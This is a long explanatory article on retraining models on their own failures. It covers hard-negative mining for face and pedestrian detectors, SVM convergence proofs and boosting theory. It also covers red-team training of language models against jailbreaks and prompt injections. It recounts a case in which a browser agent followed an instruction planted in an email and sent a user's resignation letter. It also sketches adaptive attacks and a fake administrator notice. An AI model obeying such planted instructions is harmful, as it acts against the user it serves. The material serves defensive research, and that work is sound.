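# Retraining AI models on their own failures: when it converges and when it overfits

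## What is failure mining, and what would count as success?

Failure mining is a method of improving a machine-learning model, which is a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting a large set of numbers until its outputs fit a collection of examples, the training data. Developers search for inputs on which the model fails, add them to the training data with correct answers attached, and train the model again. These steps make up one round. The retrained model has different weaknesses, so developers often run further rounds. Computer-vision researchers call the procedure bootstrapping or hard-negative mining. AI laboratories use much the same procedure on chatbots and on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser, and they usually call the search red-teaming.

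Failure mining is appealing because it promises more efficient training. A model that already handles most inputs learns little from another random batch, so it makes sense to train it on its own mistakes, which contain what it has yet to learn. But those mistakes come from one particular search, and a model can improve on everything that search finds while remaining nearly as unreliable in use as before.

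### A face detector that collects its own false alarms

An early face detector slid a small window across a photograph, at many positions and sizes, and used a classifier to label the contents of each window "face" or "not a face". Training such a classifier takes examples of both. Kah-Kay Sung and Tomaso Poggio, who built a detector of this kind in the mid-1990s, started with 1,067 pictures of faces and expanded them to 4,150 by adding mirror images and slight rotations. Non-face examples are harder to choose, because nearly every patch of nearly every picture is one. For detectors that slide a window, *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016) reports up to 100,000 background examples for every object.

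Sung and Poggio let the detector choose:

1. Train the classifier on the faces and a small set of non-faces.
2. Run the detector over a series of random images.
3. Collect the non-face windows that it marks as faces (its false alarms, or false positives).
4. Add them to the training data, labelled as non-faces.
5. Retrain, and go back to step 2.

They ended with 47,316 training windows, about 43,000 of them non-faces. Around the same time, Rowley, Baluja and Kanade trained a neural network in a similar way in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*. They did so because it is difficult to choose non-faces by hand when the examples have to span the entire space of images without a face.

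Labeling takes almost no work here, because anything the detector marks in a picture without faces is a mistake. But the picture must actually have no faces in it. Canévet and Fleuret (2014), in *Efficient Sample Mining for Object Detection*, used a standard collection of about 900 face-free backgrounds and still removed three images that contained a skull or a baby.

Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs used the method to detect pedestrians in 2005, with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes and tries to keep a clear margin on both sides. They ran one round and added every false positive they found to the training set. Later groups ran two or more rounds, according to Canévet and Fleuret, and Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues ran up to ten, adding a few thousand examples each time. Felzenszwalb's group also proved that a form of the procedure for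 SVMs converges to the best solution for the whole pool of examples. With other kinds of classifier, practitioners usually ran one round and had no such proof.

The search collects hard negatives. A negative is an example without the target object, and Canévet and Fleuret call a negative *x* hard for the classifier *f* if *f*(*x*) ≥ *m*, for some fixed threshold *m*. With *m* = 0, the hard negatives are the windows that the detector wrongly accepts. The usual threshold for an SVM is −1, which also includes windows that the detector only narrowly rejects. Because hardness depends on the current model, a hard window may become easy after retraining, so the search has to start again each time.

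This scheme is slow for deep neural networks because they learn through hundreds of thousands of small updates, and training has to stop each time a large pool of images is scanned. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* shortens each round to a single update. The network processes all the candidate regions in one or two images, and the update uses only those with the highest loss, the numerical measure of error that training tries to reduce.

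### A language model that trains on successful attacks

With language models, an attacker searches for failures in a defender model, which is then trained on them, and the loop repeats. The attacker may be a person, a program or another language model. Some attacks are jailbreaks, prompts that get the model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Others are prompt injections, where someone places text in the model's input to make it disobey its legitimate instructions.

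OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example. Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent that can read pages and click on the user's behalf. OpenAI's automated attacker put an email in a test user's inbox with an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed the instruction, and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI trained updated agents against its best attacker, prioritizing the attacks that still succeeded, and released a newly trained version to all Atlas users.

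These are the face detector's steps, but each takes more work. Developers have no ready-made pool of attacks to scan in full, so the attacker has to write them. OpenAI's attacker drafted an injection, sent it to a simulator, received a full record of how the agent would have reasoned and acted, and revised the draft. It repeated this several times. An attack developed using the responses of the model under test is called adaptive, while a static attack is written in advance and replayed unchanged.

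Labelling takes more judgement too. A person or program must decide whether the attack worked and what the defender should have done instead. For prompt injections, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) defines the right behaviour as ignoring the planted instruction and completing the original task. GPT-Red is the attacker that OpenAI built after the Atlas work, and OpenAI used the attacks to train the company's GPT-5.6 models. Developers can then retrain the model through supervised fine-tuning, in which they show it worked examples of good responses, or through reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own responses and receives a numerical reward for the good ones.

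Developers also have to choose how much old data to keep. *Active Attacks* (2025) pools the attack prompts from all rounds and trains the final defender on the mixture, so that newer attacks don't crowd out earlier ones. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) can replay earlier safety examples and include ordinary tasks such as mathematics problems. Its training loop is a good example of the current form. Each round runs several attack methods against the model and uses the successful attacks as training material. An automated search then tries different ways of training on them. The version with the largest safety gain becomes the next round's target, provided that it still follows instructions and has not begun to refuse too many harmless requests.

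### Four measures of the same round

Suppose a developer runs one round on a model *f* and gets a new model *g*. At least four numbers could describe the outcome.

The easiest measure to obtain is *failure on the mined examples*, which is how often *g* fails on the inputs that the search collected from *f*. The developer has just trained *g* on these inputs, so a low rate shows little more than that *g* learned them. Sung and Poggio's classifier reached zero error on its training set, which included the mined false alarms. But the full detector found 79.9% of the 149 faces in 23 photographs of mixed quality and raised five new false alarms.

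*Success of the same attacker* is a separate measure, in which the attacker searches again, this time against *g*. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) claims that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. (A direct injection arrives in the user's own message, an indirect one in third-party material such as a web page.) This figure measures success of the same attacker because GPT-5.6 Sol had trained on GPT-Red's output and was then tested by GPT-Red.

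*Success of a different attacker* is a better measure of weaknesses that the training search never exploited. Zheng and colleagues kept X-Teaming, an adaptive multi-turn attack, out of their training loop. Its average success rate across four models fell from 86.01% before the process to 31.45% after. Such a test means little unless the attacker can adapt. Wallace and colleagues replayed human-written injections from a 2025 competition on GPT-5.6, and none succeeded once a person had corrected a grading mistake. But that test was static, because the competitors had written their attacks against earlier models and could not adapt them to the new one.

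The last measure is the *deployment failure rate*, the probability that the model *g* fails on an input drawn from *D*, the stream of inputs it meets in use. For a browser agent, *D* is mostly honest email and ordinary web pages, with an occasional hostile message, so the rate may be tiny, and estimating it takes a great many samples. *D* also changes over time, since attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working.

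The deployment failure rate should also count over-blocking, which is the refusal of harmless requests. OpenAI points out that a model can look safer by refusing more or by becoming less capable. A model that refused everything would never give an attacker harmful output, but it would be useless to its customers.

Researchers report both attacker measures as an attack success rate (ASR). ASR usually means the share of attempts that succeed, but *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) warns that definitions vary between studies and that a high ASR can hide a lack of variety among the attacks. Within a single paper, Wallace and colleagues define ASR as the percentage of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds in one experiment, and as the average over attempts in another. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success and the attacker makes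 ten attempts per test case, ASR is 5% when counted by attempts but about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) when counted by test cases. An ASR is therefore nearly uninterpretable unless its unit is stated. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparing ASRs that measure different things.

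### What "converges" can mean

People who say that a mining loop has converged may mean that the search finds nothing new. In vision, this can be verified. The pool of images is finite, a program can check every window in it, and an SVM loop can run until its working set holds all the support vectors, the examples that determine where the boundary lies. Language models can't be checked this way because nobody can scan every possible input, such as every possible email. If an attacker finds no new failures, the model may have become robust, or the attacker may have no new kinds of attack to try.

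Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender against each other. The attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker moved on to another. A developer who stopped during a dip could have mistaken it for convergence. In preliminary runs with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of strategies, a problem known as mode collapse. A search that has collapsed in this way can find no failures even though it has left most strategies untried.

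"Converges" may also mean that the score levels off. Zheng and colleagues' training loop ends when no candidate update passes the checks on safety and general ability, or when it reaches a preset number of rounds. Attacks may still succeed at that point. Wrong or ambiguous labels in an evaluation can also cause a plateau, since they sometimes keep every model below a perfect score.

For users, success means that the deployment failure rate has fallen to a target, such as one failure in 100,000 tasks. OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully "solved" and has a similar aim, to lower real-world risk, but doesn't attach a number to it. A retraining loop can meet such a target while its search is still finding failures, if those failures hardly ever occur in use. The search can also stop finding failures while the deployment failure rate is still far above the target.

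### Overfitting, with an invented example

In machine learning, a model overfits when it gets better on its training examples but not on new ones. For failure mining, we can define this more precisely by saying that the loop overfits when the model improves on the mined examples and against the attacker that found them, but not against a different attacker or in deployment.

In this invented example, an office assistant built on a language model has four types of failure, and 60 of every 100,000 tasks involve an attack of one of these types. Before retraining, half the attacks of each type succeed, causing 30 failures. The developer's attacker writes only short texts, so it finds only the first two types, and it splits its attempts evenly between them. Retraining eliminates both types and does not affect the other two.

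| Type of attack | Attacks per 100,000 tasks | Failures before | Failures after | Share of the attacker's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in an email | 12 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| Instruction on a web page | 8 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| Instruction inside a picture | 24 | 12 | 12 | 0% |
| Pressure over a long conversation | 16 | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 20 | 100% |

The attacker's ASR, counted by attempts, falls from 50% to zero, while the deployment failure rate falls by a third, from 30 to 20 per 100,000. Both figures are correct, but they weight the same weaknesses differently. If *qᵢ* is the chance that an attack of type *i* succeeds, *pᵢ* is the frequency of that type in use, and *aᵢ* is its share of the attacker's attempts, then the deployment failure rate is the sum of *pᵢqᵢ* and the ASR is the sum of *aᵢqᵢ*. The attacker never tries pictures or long conversations, so *aᵢ* =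 0 for both, and the ASR after retraining would be zero whether those attacks worked half the time or every time. Another round with this attacker would find no failures to train on, so the loop would stop with the deployment failure rate still at 20 per 100,000.

This is a partial success, and the ASR overstates it. A small change to the example turns it into true overfitting. Suppose all the attacker's texts open with the same fake notice from an administrator, and retraining teaches the assistant only to disregard that notice. The attacker uses no other opening, so its ASR again drops to zero. But real attackers word their emails and web pages differently, so the assistant still fails 30 times in 100,000 tasks.

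Testing with a different attacker would expose the second case only if the developer picked the right attacker. An attacker that hides instructions in pictures succeeds half the time in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. An attacker that writes emails with a new opening can, because it fails if retraining fixed the weakness but still succeeds half the time if the assistant learned only to spot the notice.

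## When is hard-negative mining guaranteed to converge?

One image can yield 100,000 background windows, so a detector's pool of negatives soon outgrows a computer's memory. *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, by Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, proves convergence for a mining loop that trains on a small part of the pool at a time. The proof relies on the loss that an SVM minimises.

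### The margin and the hinge loss

A linear SVM describes each example *x* by a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds the results to get a score *f*(*x*). It accepts the example if the score is zero or more. Let *y* = +1 for an example that contains the object and −1 for background. Then *y f*(*x*) is positive when the classifier is right, and grows as the example moves further from the boundary.

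Training can penalize even a correct answer. The penalty is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *y f*(*x*)), which is zero only when *y f*(*x*) is at least 1. The margin is the band of scores between −1 and 1. A background window that scores −3 has a loss of 0. A window that scores −0.4 is on the correct side of the boundary but inside the margin, so its loss is 0.6. A false alarm with a score of 2 has a loss of 3.

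Training looks for the weights, together written *β*, that minimise

*L*(*β*, *P*) = ½‖*β*‖² + *c* × (sum of the hinge losses over the pool *P*).

Here ‖*β*‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and the constant *c* sets how much the losses matter compared with keeping the weights small. Smaller weights give a wider margin. This objective is strictly convex, so it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, and a procedure that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck anywhere else.

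Most background windows end up well outside the margin, where their loss is exactly zero, so deleting them all would not move the minimum of the training objective. But nobody knows which windows these are until the SVM is trained, and mining solves this problem.

### The cache algorithm

Felzenszwalb and colleagues call an example hard for the current weights if *y f*(*x*) < 1, so that it is either misclassified or inside the margin. An example is easy if *y f*(*x*) > 1. An example at exactly 1 sits on the edge of the margin and is neither. The loop keeps a working set of examples, the cache *K*, and repeats four steps:

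1. Train the SVM to its optimum on the cache.
2. Search the whole pool for hard examples. If the cache already contains all of them, stop.
3. Remove some or all of the easy examples from the cache. (Removing none is also allowed.)
4. Add examples from the pool, including at least one hard example that the cache lacked, and return to step 1.

When the loop stops, the model's weights are optimal for the whole pool. To see why, let *β* be the optimal weights for the final cache and *β*\* the optimal weights for the pool.

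- *L*(*β*\*, *P*) ≥ *L*(*β*\*, *K*), because the pool contains everything in the cache and extra examples can only add loss.
- *L*(*β*\*, *K*) ≥ *L*(*β*, *K*), because no weights do better on the cache than *β*.
- *L*(*β*, *K*) = *L*(*β*, *P*), because every hard example is in the cache, so the examples outside it have zero loss.

Together these give *L*(*β*\*, *P*) ≥ *L*(*β*, *P*). Since *β*\* is the only set of weights that minimizes *L* on the pool, *β* = *β*\*.

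The loop must also stop eventually, because the lowest objective value that any weights can reach on the current cache rises in every round. Removing easy examples doesn't change this minimum, since they have zero loss at the current weights and at all weights close by. Adding a hard example raises it, because the old weights now incur an additional loss and all other weights were already worse on the old cache. The loop can therefore never return to an earlier cache, and a finite pool has only finitely many possible caches.

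This argument puts no useful limit on the number of rounds. Six examples have 64 possible subsets, and each further example doubles the count.

### Six windows on a line

Suppose a single number *x* describes each window. The pool has two faces, at 10 and 12, and four non-faces, at 0, 2, 5 and 6. The score is *f*(*x*) = *wx* + *b*, where *w* and *b* both count as weights, and *c* = 20. The cache always contains both faces, and it starts with one non-face, the one at 0.

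| Training run | Non-faces in cache | Score *f*(*x*) | Boundary | Hard examples in pool | Objective on cache | Objective on pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2*x* − 1 | 5 | 2, 5, 6 | 0.5 | 52.5 |
| 2 | 0, 5 | 0.4*x* − 3 | 7.5 | 6 | 4.6 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 5, 6 | 0.5*x* − 4 | 8 | none | 8.1 | 8.1 |

After the first run, the non-faces at 5 and 6 score 0 and 0.2, so both are false alarms. The non-face at 2 scores −0.6, which is correct but inside the margin. Suppose the search returns only the example at 5. The non-face at 0 scores exactly −1, so it isn't easy and has to stay.

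After the second run, the classifier gets all six windows right. A loop that collected only false alarms would stop here, with the boundary at 7.5. But the window at 6 scores −0.6 and still has a nonzero loss, so the cache algorithm adds it. It can remove the window at 0, which now scores −3. The third run puts the boundary at 8, halfway between the nearest face and the nearest non-face. The algorithm then searches a final time and finds no hard examples.

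If the first search had returned the window at 6 instead, the loop would have reached the same boundary after one update. The choice of hard example affects how long the loop takes, but not the boundary it reaches.

The last two columns also help a developer who has to stop early, because they bound the optimum for the pool. That optimum is at least the objective on the cache and at most the current weights' objective on the pool, so after the second run it is between 4.6 and 12.6.

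### What the proof requires

The guarantee depends on four conditions.

The convergence guarantee requires a finite pool that the developer can search completely. The loop must end because the pool is finite, and the complete search justifies stopping. If the search misses a hard example, the cache may look complete when it isn't, and the weights may be wrong for the pool.

The guarantee requires the labels to stay fixed from one round to the next, so that the objective remains the same function. The labels don't have to be correct. If some background windows actually contain unlabelled faces, the loop is still guaranteed to converge, but to the best classifier for the wrong labels.

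The guarantee requires a convex objective that training minimises exactly. Without a unique minimum, the loop could stop at weights that work well for the cached examples but are far from the best for the full pool.

*A safe rule for discarding examples.* The loop may drop only examples that have no effect on the current solution. A careless rule can make it run forever. For example, a developer might have a face at the point (2, 2) in a plane and non-faces at (2, 0) and (0, 2), and keep only the face and the latest false alarm. A classifier trained on the face and (2, 0) gives (0, 2) a score of 1.8, which is a false alarm. The developer swaps the two non-faces and retrains, and now (2, 0) scores 1.8. The two will keep replacing each other in every round. The safe rule keeps (2, 0) in the cache because it lies on the edge of the margin. With both non-faces in the cache, the SVM finds a diagonal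 boundary that rejects them both.

The safe rule is possible because the hinge loss is exactly zero outside the margin. If the loss were only very small there, every example left out of the cache would still influence the optimum.

### Detectors with movable parts

The detector that Felzenszwalb and colleagues built had more structure than a linear SVM. It combined a coarse template of the whole object with finer templates for its parts, such as a head or a shoulder, and each part could shift slightly for a penalty in the score. The training images had a box around each object but did not mark its parts, so training had to infer their hidden, or latent, positions. The group therefore called the method a latent SVM. A window's score is its highest score over all placements of the parts.

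Taking the highest score keeps the loss convex for a background window, since the maximum of several linear functions is convex. For a window with the object, the loss contains the negative of that maximum, which is concave, so the overall objective can have several local minima.

The group handled this by alternating between two steps. For each object, they chose the part positions that scored highest under the current weights. Then they held those positions fixed and looked for the best weights, which is a convex problem again. A version of the cache algorithm solves it exactly if it runs until no hard examples remain outside the cache.

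They left the part positions free in background windows because a detector should reject such a window wherever it places the parts. If they had fixed these positions too, training could have lowered the score of one arrangement while another still caused a false alarm.

The guarantee holds for each convex subproblem, with its finite pool, fixed labels and safe discarding, but not for the alternating procedure as a whole. Neither step can make the objective worse, but the procedure may end in a local optimum, and a bad starting point can produce a bad detector. Girshick and Malik, in *Training deformable part models with decorrelated features*, likewise describe the outcome as a stationary point, where the objective is locally flat but not necessarily at its lowest value.

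In their experiments, Felzenszwalb and colleagues didn't run even the inner loop to the end. For practical reasons, they mined a fixed number of times and stopped collecting examples when they reached a memory limit. Their detector still had the best score in 9 of 20 categories and the second best in 8 on PASCAL VOC 2008, a standard benchmark for object detection, so the loop can evidently be useful without meeting the theorem's conditions.

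### Prompts and neural networks

The conditions mostly fail when the pool is every possible prompt and the model is a neural network.

The pool can still be finite, but it is too large for any developer to search, so step 2 of the algorithm has no equivalent. If a model reads text as fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of 100 fragments. Labels may also change between rounds if the person or program judging the answers applies a different standard.

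A neural network's training objective isn't convex in its weights, and training usually stops when the budget runs out or progress slows. Two runs on the same data can end with different weights. Even if a developer restricted the pool to 10,000 fixed prompts and checked every one after each round, they would have no proof that retraining leads to the best possible network for those prompts. The check would show whether the current model passes all 10,000, but not how it performs on other prompts.

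Discarding examples is also riskier with neural networks, which usually train with a log loss that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right answer but never reaches zero. With this loss, no example is easy in the sense the proof needs, and leaving one out changes the objective. In the SVM loop, the next complete search will find any discarded example that has become hard again, but a language model's attacker may never retry an old prompt that has started to work again. This is one reason to keep old attacks in the training mixture, as *Active Attacks* does.

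Retraining a language model on its own failures may still converge, but this has to be shown by experiment because the SVM proof doesn't apply to language models.

### The optimum for a pool can still make many errors

Even where the theorem applies in full, it covers only the examples in the pool. Mining gives the same classifier as training on the whole pool at once, so it saves memory and computation but can't make the classifier more accurate than full training. In the example with six windows, the final classifier is optimal for the pool, but it would give a new non-face at *x* = 9 a score of 0.5 and raise a false alarm.

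To measure how much the choice of pool matters, Girshick and Malik trained a Dalal-Triggs-style pedestrian detector several times, mining hard negatives from different numbers of pedestrian-free images. They scored it by average precision (AP), which combines the share of reported detections that are correct with the share of pedestrians found, and is 100% for a perfect detector.

| Images available for mining | Average precision | Standard deviation over 20 random draws |
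|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.6% | 20.4 points |
| 8 | 67.4% | 7.1 points |
| 64 | 76.2% | 0.7 points |
| 1,218 (all) | 80% | not applicable |

The theorem holds for a pool of two images as well as for a pool of 1,218. But with two images, the result depended heavily on which two the researchers happened to draw. By 64 images, the detector was within four points of its best score, and which images they drew hardly mattered.

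Pedestrians in this dataset were also fairly easy to separate from the background. Girshick and Malik cite an earlier detector that reached 75% without hard negatives, using only the average statistics of image patches. On the more varied PASCAL VOC 2007 images, their own method without hard negatives scored 18.0%, compared with 34.5% for a latent SVM with mining. Mining doesn't explain the whole gap, because the simpler method also learned each part separately, and learning the parts jointly added about four points.

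### How many rounds did practitioners run?

Dalal and Triggs retrained once in 2005. Wojek, Walk and Schiele, in *Multi-Cue Onboard Pedestrian Detection*, used a two-step process to train detectors for a camera in a moving car. They added street scenes to the usual pedestrian-free images and let the search include detections on body parts, which were common false alarms. They also merged overlapping false alarms before retraining, so that an object that set off the detector at twenty neighbouring positions would not count twenty times. Merging departs from the cache algorithm because it changes the weight of each mistake in the objective, but it matches a driver's likely concern, the number of separate false alarms in an image.

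Walk, Majer and colleagues (2010) reported in *New Features and Insights for Pedestrian Detection* that the number of rounds of hard-negative mining had "a drastic influence" on how well different combinations of image features and classifiers performed, both in absolute terms and relative to one another. A comparison of two detectors after one round could therefore favour the one that would perform worse after more rounds.

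Later users drew conflicting rules from this work. *How to train your dragon* (Trichet and Bremond, 2019) cites it for the claim that two rounds are optimal, and advises against more because of the risk of overfitting. *HOG-based Pedestriant Detector Training*, eVS embedded Vision Systems' guide to training a commercial pedestrian detector, cites the same work for a minimum of two rounds. According to the guide, performance with fewer rounds depends heavily on the initial training set. The company recommends three rounds because it usually saw no improvement after that.

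The two rules may differ because they concern different classifiers. The guide concerns a linear SVM, and its explanation fits the theorem, since the optimum for the whole pool doesn't depend on which examples were in the first cache. More rounds should therefore reduce the starting set's influence. Trichet and Bremond used AdaBoost and random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no such guarantee. To reduce the risk of overfitting, they built new training examples from pairs of misclassified ones, combining the upper-half features of one with the lower-half features of the other. Their warning could also apply to an SVM, because the optimum for the pool may do worse on new images than weights from an earlier round. The theorem doesn't cover performance on new images, so a developer would have to test it on images not used in the search.

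### Mining during a neural network's training

By the mid-2010s the leading detectors were neural networks, and some had dropped mining. Fast R-CNN, a 2015 detector that classifies candidate regions of an image, instead sampled background regions at random from those that slightly overlapped an object. Its designer assumed these would be the most confusing. This sampling missed difficult background elsewhere in the image.

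*Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* replaced this rule with a search for hard examples during every training update. When several high-loss regions covered nearly the same area, the method kept only the one with the highest loss, for much the same reason that Wojek and colleagues merged their false alarms. On PASCAL VOC 2007, with the VGG16 image network, mean average precision (AP averaged over the 20 object categories) rose from 67.2% to 69.9%. On the larger and harder COCO dataset, under a stricter scoring rule, it rose from 19.7% to 22.6%.

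Selecting hard examples accounted for less than half of the gain on VOC 2007. Training on all the regions, with a suitably adjusted learning rate, already gave a score of 68.7%, and restricting each update to the hard regions added 1.2 points. Scores rose by 8.7 points for bottles and 7.8 for televisions, but fell by 3.4 for aeroplanes and 2.5 for sofas.

The researchers had no convergence proof, but they ran a test like the one in the last column of the six-window table. Every 20,000 updates, they ran the current network over the entire training set and computed its average loss on all regions, easy and hard. A method that did well only on the examples it selected would have had a high average. Online mining had the lowest average loss of the training methods they compared, so concentrating on hard regions had not hurt performance on the rest of the pool.

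## Why can progress stall after a few rounds?

The convergence proof for SVMs needs a convex objective that training minimises exactly. Boosting, a close relative of failure mining, combines many poor classifiers into a good one and only needs each of them to do slightly better than guessing. But boosting keeps all the earlier models, along with a weight for each example that grows whenever a model gets it wrong. A red-team loop usually discards both, and without them it can stall even if its search finds every failure.

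### Boosting reweights mistakes and lets every classifier vote

AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, comes from Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*. It starts with a fixed set of labelled examples, usually with equal weights that add up to 1. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the weighted examples, and let *e* be the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
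2. Multiply the weight of every example it gets right by *e*/(1 − *e*), which is less than 1 if the classifier beats guessing.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1.

Suppose there are ten examples with a weight of 0.1 each, and the classifier gets six right. Then *e* = 0.4, and the weights of those six shrink by a third. After rescaling, each of the four mistakes weighs 0.125 and each of the other six examples about 0.083. The four mistakes now hold exactly half the total weight, so the old classifier does no better than a coin toss on the new weights. The update always has this effect, which forces the next classifier to learn something different.

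After *T* rounds, all *T* classifiers vote, with more weight given to the more accurate ones. Freund and Schapire proved that if every new classifier's weighted error is at most ½ − *γ*, for some fixed *γ* above zero (the weak-learning condition), the vote's error on the training examples is at most exp(−2*γ*²*T*). If each classifier has a weighted error of 40%, *γ* = 0.1 and the bound is exp(−0.02*T*). The bound is still 13.5% after 100 rounds and takes 231 rounds to fall below 1%.

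Voting achieves this only with the reweighting, which keeps the classifiers from all making the same mistakes. If a developer trained 231 classifiers on the same unweighted data, they might all be wrong on the same examples, and so would their vote. The same formula also bounds the chance that a majority of *T* independent voters is wrong when each is right with probability ½ + *γ*.

The weak-learning condition gets harder to meet as the weights shift towards difficult examples, a shift that Freund and Schapire expected to raise the classifiers' errors. The bound also covers only the training examples. Each round makes the combined classifier more complex, which weakens the theoretical guarantee that its error on new data will be close to its training error.

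A red-team loop usually keeps only its latest model, and AdaBoost's theorem guarantees very little about that model. The 231st classifier is right 60% of the time on examples weighted towards its predecessors' mistakes, and may be right less often on ordinary examples. Keeping all the models is rarely practical for a chatbot. Running hundreds of language models on every request would be expensive. They could vote on whether to block a request, but it isn't obvious how they would vote on the wording of an answer.

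### With a perfect learner, three models are enough

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses a loop that looks more like red-teaming. A dynamic benchmark is a dataset that people keep extending with examples the current model gets wrong. In the simplest version, called the path design, each round trains a model on the current data, and annotators then find its errors. The next dataset mixes those errors with the original data and the errors of all earlier models. After the last round, a vote combines the models' predictions.

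The analysis generously assumes that annotators find every error, label it correctly, and report errors in proportion to how often they occur in the target distribution, which contains all the inputs that matter. It also assumes that some classifier available to the learner makes no errors. But each model the learner produces can be wrong on up to a share *ε* of the data it trained on.

Even a perfect learner, with *ε* = 0, makes mistakes if the original data leave out some kinds of input. The annotators add all the errors of the first model, A, to the data, so the second model, B, gets them all right and can make mistakes only on other inputs. The third model, C, avoids the mistakes of both A and B. At most one of the three is therefore wrong on any input, so their majority vote is always right.

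Even with a perfect learner and perfect annotators, the latest model on its own has no such guarantee. Since no two models share an error, at most 100 models in the whole sequence can have an error rate above 1%, but the latest model in any given round could be one of them.

### An imperfect learner repeats some old mistakes

Suppose *ε* = 5% and the original data match the target distribution. Model A can be wrong on up to 5% of inputs. Model B trains on a mixture of half original data and half A's errors, and can be wrong on up to 5% of that mixture. If all of B's mistakes fall among A's errors, B can repeat up to 10% of A's errors. Model C trains on equal parts original data, A's errors and B's errors, so it can repeat up to 15% of A's errors or up to 15% of B's.

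The vote fails only where at least two models fail:

- A and B both fail on at most 5% × 10% = 0.5% of inputs.
- A and C both fail on at most 5% × 15% = 0.75%.
- B and C both fail on at most 10% × 15% = 1.5%, because B may be wrong on up to 10% of ordinary inputs.

The total is 2.75%, or 11*ε*². Shirali and colleagues therefore describe the error after three rounds as of order *ε*², meaning at most a fixed multiple of *ε*². Here, *ε*² itself is 0.25%, a twentieth of the initial 5%.

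The same arithmetic gives a weaker guarantee for a developer who keeps only the latest model. The original data make up a smaller part of the mixture in each round, so the upper limit on a single model's error on ordinary inputs rises from 5% for A to 10% for B and 15% for C, though the actual errors may be lower. If the developer always kept the original data at half the mixture, the limit would stay at 10%.

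### Further rounds need not help

Shirali and colleagues also proved that for any path design with three or more rounds, and any weighting of the datasets and votes, there is a case in which the vote's error never falls below *ε*²/8. When *ε* is 5%, this bound is 0.031%, or one input in 3,200.

Their proof builds such a case. With *ε* = 5%, the case can consist of 3,200 equally common inputs. Each of the first 40 models gets 40 of them wrong, including one that every model gets wrong and 39 that no other model gets wrong. The annotators report all 40 errors each time, so the shared input makes up 2.5% of every report. However the developer mixes the reports with the original data, the shared input never exceeds 2.5% of the training set. The learner is allowed 5% error, so it need not correct this input.

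After 40 rounds, new models can start repeating all of an earlier model's mistakes. If the developer weights the original data and the 40 error reports equally, each of these 41 parts makes up about 2.4% of the training data. A 41st model that repeats all of the first model's mistakes is wrong on one entire report and on the shared input in the others. Its error on the whole mixture is 4.85%, still within the limit. Later models can do the same with whichever old mistakes currently have the least weight. Every model gets the shared input wrong, so the vote on it is always wrong too.

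Progress can stall because of a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new material. Every old failure is still in the training set, but each new failure report makes the old ones a smaller share of it, until the model can get one of them entirely wrong without exceeding its error limit.

AdaBoost would avoid this problem because it weights examples individually, so an input that every classifier gets wrong gains weight in every round. In the case with 3,200 inputs, two updates would raise the shared input's weight from 0.03% to about 33%, so a third classifier with a weighted error of at most 5% would have to get it right. Classifiers this accurate have *γ* = 0.45, so AdaBoost's bound falls below the path design's floor of 0.031% after 20 rounds.

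Shirali and colleagues judged an AdaBoost-style update impractical for their setting because it has to rescale the weights of all the examples, which is easy for a stored training set but not for every input a model might receive. They also examined an update based on the hinge loss. It is guaranteed to converge, but the bound on its error grows with the number of possible inputs, so it would be useless for a language model.

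### Searching for failures of the vote

In the path design, annotators look for errors in the latest model, although the final product is a vote among the models. A hierarchical design has them look for errors in the vote instead. Three models form a first vote, and the errors annotators find in it go into the training data for three more models, which form a second vote. The errors of both votes go into the training data for the last three models, which form a third vote. The final output is a vote among the three results.

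In the case with 3,200 inputs, the shared input is the first vote's only error. It would be the only input in the annotators' report and would make up half of the next model's training data, so that model could no longer get it wrong and stay within a 5% error limit.

Shirali and colleagues proved that this design reduces the error to order *ε*³. The first three models reduce it from *ε* to order *ε*², but the second layer can't square that to reach order *ε*⁴, because annotators still report errors in proportion to how often they occur in the target distribution. Inputs that the first vote gets wrong are rare in that distribution. If a model in the second group also gets some of them wrong, they make up only a small share of its reported errors, so the models trained after it may not learn to correct them.

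An earlier boosting method, from *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (Schapire, 1990), avoids this problem. It also uses three classifiers and a vote. The first trains on ordinary examples, the second on a sample that the first gets exactly half right, and the third on examples where the first two disagree. If each has an error of at most *α* on its own training distribution, the vote's error is at most 3*α*² − 2*α*³, or 0.725% when *α* is 5%. Replacing each classifier with a vote of three, for nine classifiers in total, lowers the bound to 0.016%, and more layers can make it as small as desired. Each inner group draws all its examples from the reweighted distribution, so common inputs don't crowd out the rare ones that matter.

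The constants in the two designs' bounds are large enough to change the practical picture:

| Quantity | Formula | *ε* = 5% | *ε* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path design, ignoring constants | *ε*² | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| Path design, guaranteed after three rounds | 11*ε*² | 2.75% | 0.11% |
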